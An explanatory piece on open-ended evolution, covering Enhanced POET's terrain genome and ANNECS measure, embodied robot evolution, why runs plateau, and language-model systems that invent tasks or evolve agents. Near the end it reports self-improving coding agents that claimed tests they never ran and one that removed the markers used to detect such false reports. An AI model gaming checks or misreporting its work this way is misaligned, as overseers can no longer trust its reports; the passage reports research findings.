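Standing up comes close to a new capability. Standing helped the walker on terrain with stumps, and the upright posture then proved useful on terrain where the early changes towards it had never been rewarded. But the score on both terrains rewarded efficient forward movement, so the walker gained a better way of doing an old task.

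### Enhanced POET and the count of new challenges

The original terrain genome could describe only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. From flat ground, 24 mutations in the right direction are enough to reach the widest permitted gap. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this genome with a small network of mathematical functions, like the one in HyperNEAT. The network takes a position along the course and returns the height of the ground there. As mutations add parts to the network, it can describe ground of any shape.

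POET then needed a new way to judge whether two terrains differ, since there were no stump heights left to compare. Wang and colleagues compared how the terrains rank the walkers. For three walkers, the ranks become 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If flat ground ranks walkers A, B and C in that order and a stumpy terrain reverses them, the distance between the terrains is

√((0.5 + 0.5)² + 0² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²) = 1.41

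The distance between two terrains is zero if the walkers rank in the same order on both, even if the terrains look different. This measure would work for tasks other than walking. On the original terrains, it led to the same variety as the hand-made measure but took 82% more computation.

The team also made the test for transfers stricter. A visiting controller had to beat the best of the resident controller's last five scores, both before and after the extra training step. The share of successful transfers fell from about 50% to 22%, yet POET solved terrains as varied and difficult as before with 20% less computation. Many of the original transfers had evidently resulted from lucky scores, like those that misled the search on AIBO.

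Wang and colleagues measure whether a run keeps producing new challenges and solutions by counting the new terrains it has created and solved. A terrain counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker later solves it. They call the total ANNECS, for "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved".

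With the original terrain genome, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. With the new one, it was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder terrains needing more training. They ran each version five times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. They also tried to solve 15 of the new terrains directly, this time with a standard reinforcement learning method as well as the evolution strategy. Direct training solved some early terrains but none of the late ones.

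A rising count of solved terrains is weaker evidence of new abilities. Enhanced POET's walkers tend to be specialists that can fail when only the spacing of the bumps changes. The count could therefore keep rising as narrow walkers relearn to cross each new pattern of bumps. Testing early and late walkers on the same unfamiliar terrains would show whether skills accumulate.

### Robots that pass on their own genomes

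Physical robots have not come as far. In embodied evolution, robots run the whole genetic algorithm among themselves while they work, so no central computer chooses the parents. Watson, Ficici and Pollack described the first example in 2002, with eight small wheeled robots that had to find a light. The light-seekers that spun in loops came from this project.

Each robot tracked its success as a virtual energy level. Robots with more energy broadcast their genes more often, over a short range, and accepted genes from others less readily. Successful genes therefore spread through the group. Eight robots also complete eight times as many trials an hour as one, and nobody has to carry them back to a starting point.

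The robots learned to find the light, but the task, the bodies and the few numbers in the genome were all fixed. In 2012, Bredeche and colleagues ran a later version, without a score, on 20 small wheeled robots. Each robot broadcast its genome to nearby robots, and at the end of its "life" it adopted a slightly mutated copy of a random genome it had received. Genomes that made robots meet each other spread for that reason alone. This is closer to natural selection, but the researchers describe the population settling on a shared strategy, whereas open-ended evolution should keep branching into different ones.

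Other groups want the bodies to evolve too. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (2020) describes the usual plan, the "Triangle of Life", in which a robot starts as a genome, is built, and must learn to control its body before it is allowed to reproduce. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) explains that this learning is necessary because a mixture of two parents' controllers will not generally suit a mixture of their bodies. In 2017, Jelisavcic and colleagues reported one complete cycle with physical robots, in which two parents produced one child.

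The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British universities and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that began in 2018, set out to automate the building of robots. A 3D printer makes the skeleton, and a robot arm attaches ready-made "organs" such as wheels, joints and sensors. The project built this system and produced working robots with it, but most of its evolution took place in simulation. There appears to be no published run in which printed robots evolved over many physical generations.

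Time is one obstacle. If printing and assembling a robot takes four hours, building 20 generations of 20 robots takes one machine 67 days, not counting the time the robots need to learn to move. DyRET avoids this by adjusting its leg length instead of being rebuilt, and *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* concludes from that work that body and control can evolve together on hardware. But DyRET can change only the length of its legs, so evolution cannot give it more of them.

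### Why new abilities might keep appearing

People who expect unforeseen abilities to keep appearing usually begin with biology, the one process known to have produced them for billions of years. Organisms create opportunities for each other, as when trees with high leaves made a giraffe's long neck useful. POET imitates this by changing terrains and walkers together, which worked for tens of thousands of iterations. But the biosphere is a single example, and it had evolving bodies, an enormous population and all of chemistry to work with. Even then, Packard and colleagues note, the biologists who described the major transitions in evolution thought these transitions could easily not have happened and might never happen again.

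The walking experiments give better support to the stepping-stone argument, illustrated by the alien's face that became a car, and POET's results fit it well. The same training method failed when applied directly to the difficult terrains and when given a planned series of terrains, but succeeded when controllers were transferred between terrains. However, the resulting abilities were ways of crossing difficult ground, and the score had rewarded crossing ground from the first iteration.

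Repurposed traits, like the feathers that first kept dinosaurs warm, would be the strongest evidence. The upright walker is the clearest example, and the kneeling walker is a proper control because it trained for as long without standing up. But the upright walker is one case picked from three runs, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

### Why runs level off

Critics can point to what POET keeps fixed. Its walker has four motors, so there is a limit to how wide a gap it can jump, however the terrains evolve. Its sensors detect the ground and its own body, and the score measures forward movement, so abilities such as carrying something or signalling to another robot cannot evolve. Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 that open-ended evolution requires a representation that does not limit how complex an individual can become, a condition that a fixed body with a fixed network does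 not meet.

Results from long runs support the critics. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, a simulated agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, remained open-ended for about a month. They expect POET to stop being open-ended once its walkers can cross every terrain it can generate. Wang and colleagues expect the same of Enhanced POET, because it must eventually run out of obstacle shapes that a walker can physically cross.

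But a plateau shows only where one set-up stops. The original POET levelled off at 20,000 iterations, and a richer terrain genome, a new measure of difference and stricter transfers kept it going past 60,000. The terrain generator had been a tighter limit than the body, and people, rather than evolution, raised that limit. Packard and colleagues describe a related distinction by Rasmussen and Sibani, between exploring a fixed space of possibilities and expanding the space itself. The walking experiments have explored fixed spaces extensively, but have so far depended on their designers to expand them.

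### Language models as inventors of tasks and agents

Having a language model propose tasks is one way around the limits of a fixed task generator. *OMNI* (2023) used a language model to choose tasks that people were likely to find interesting, and agents trained on those tasks did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also used a language model to write the code for each new environment.

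More recent systems evolve AI agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools. An archive keeps earlier versions as possible parents for new ones. The success rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 successor called Hyperagents can edit its own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges each agent by all its descendants.

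Exploits appeared here too. Some agents reported tests they had never run. When the researchers scored agents on reducing these false reports, one agent removed the markers used to detect them.

These systems share an archive and selection with the evolution of gaits, but little else. As in Eureka, the language model makes deliberate changes rather than random ones. The genome is program code that can grow, rather than a fixed list of numbers. The trial is a set of tests on a computer, with no floor, motor or falling body to correct a mistaken score.
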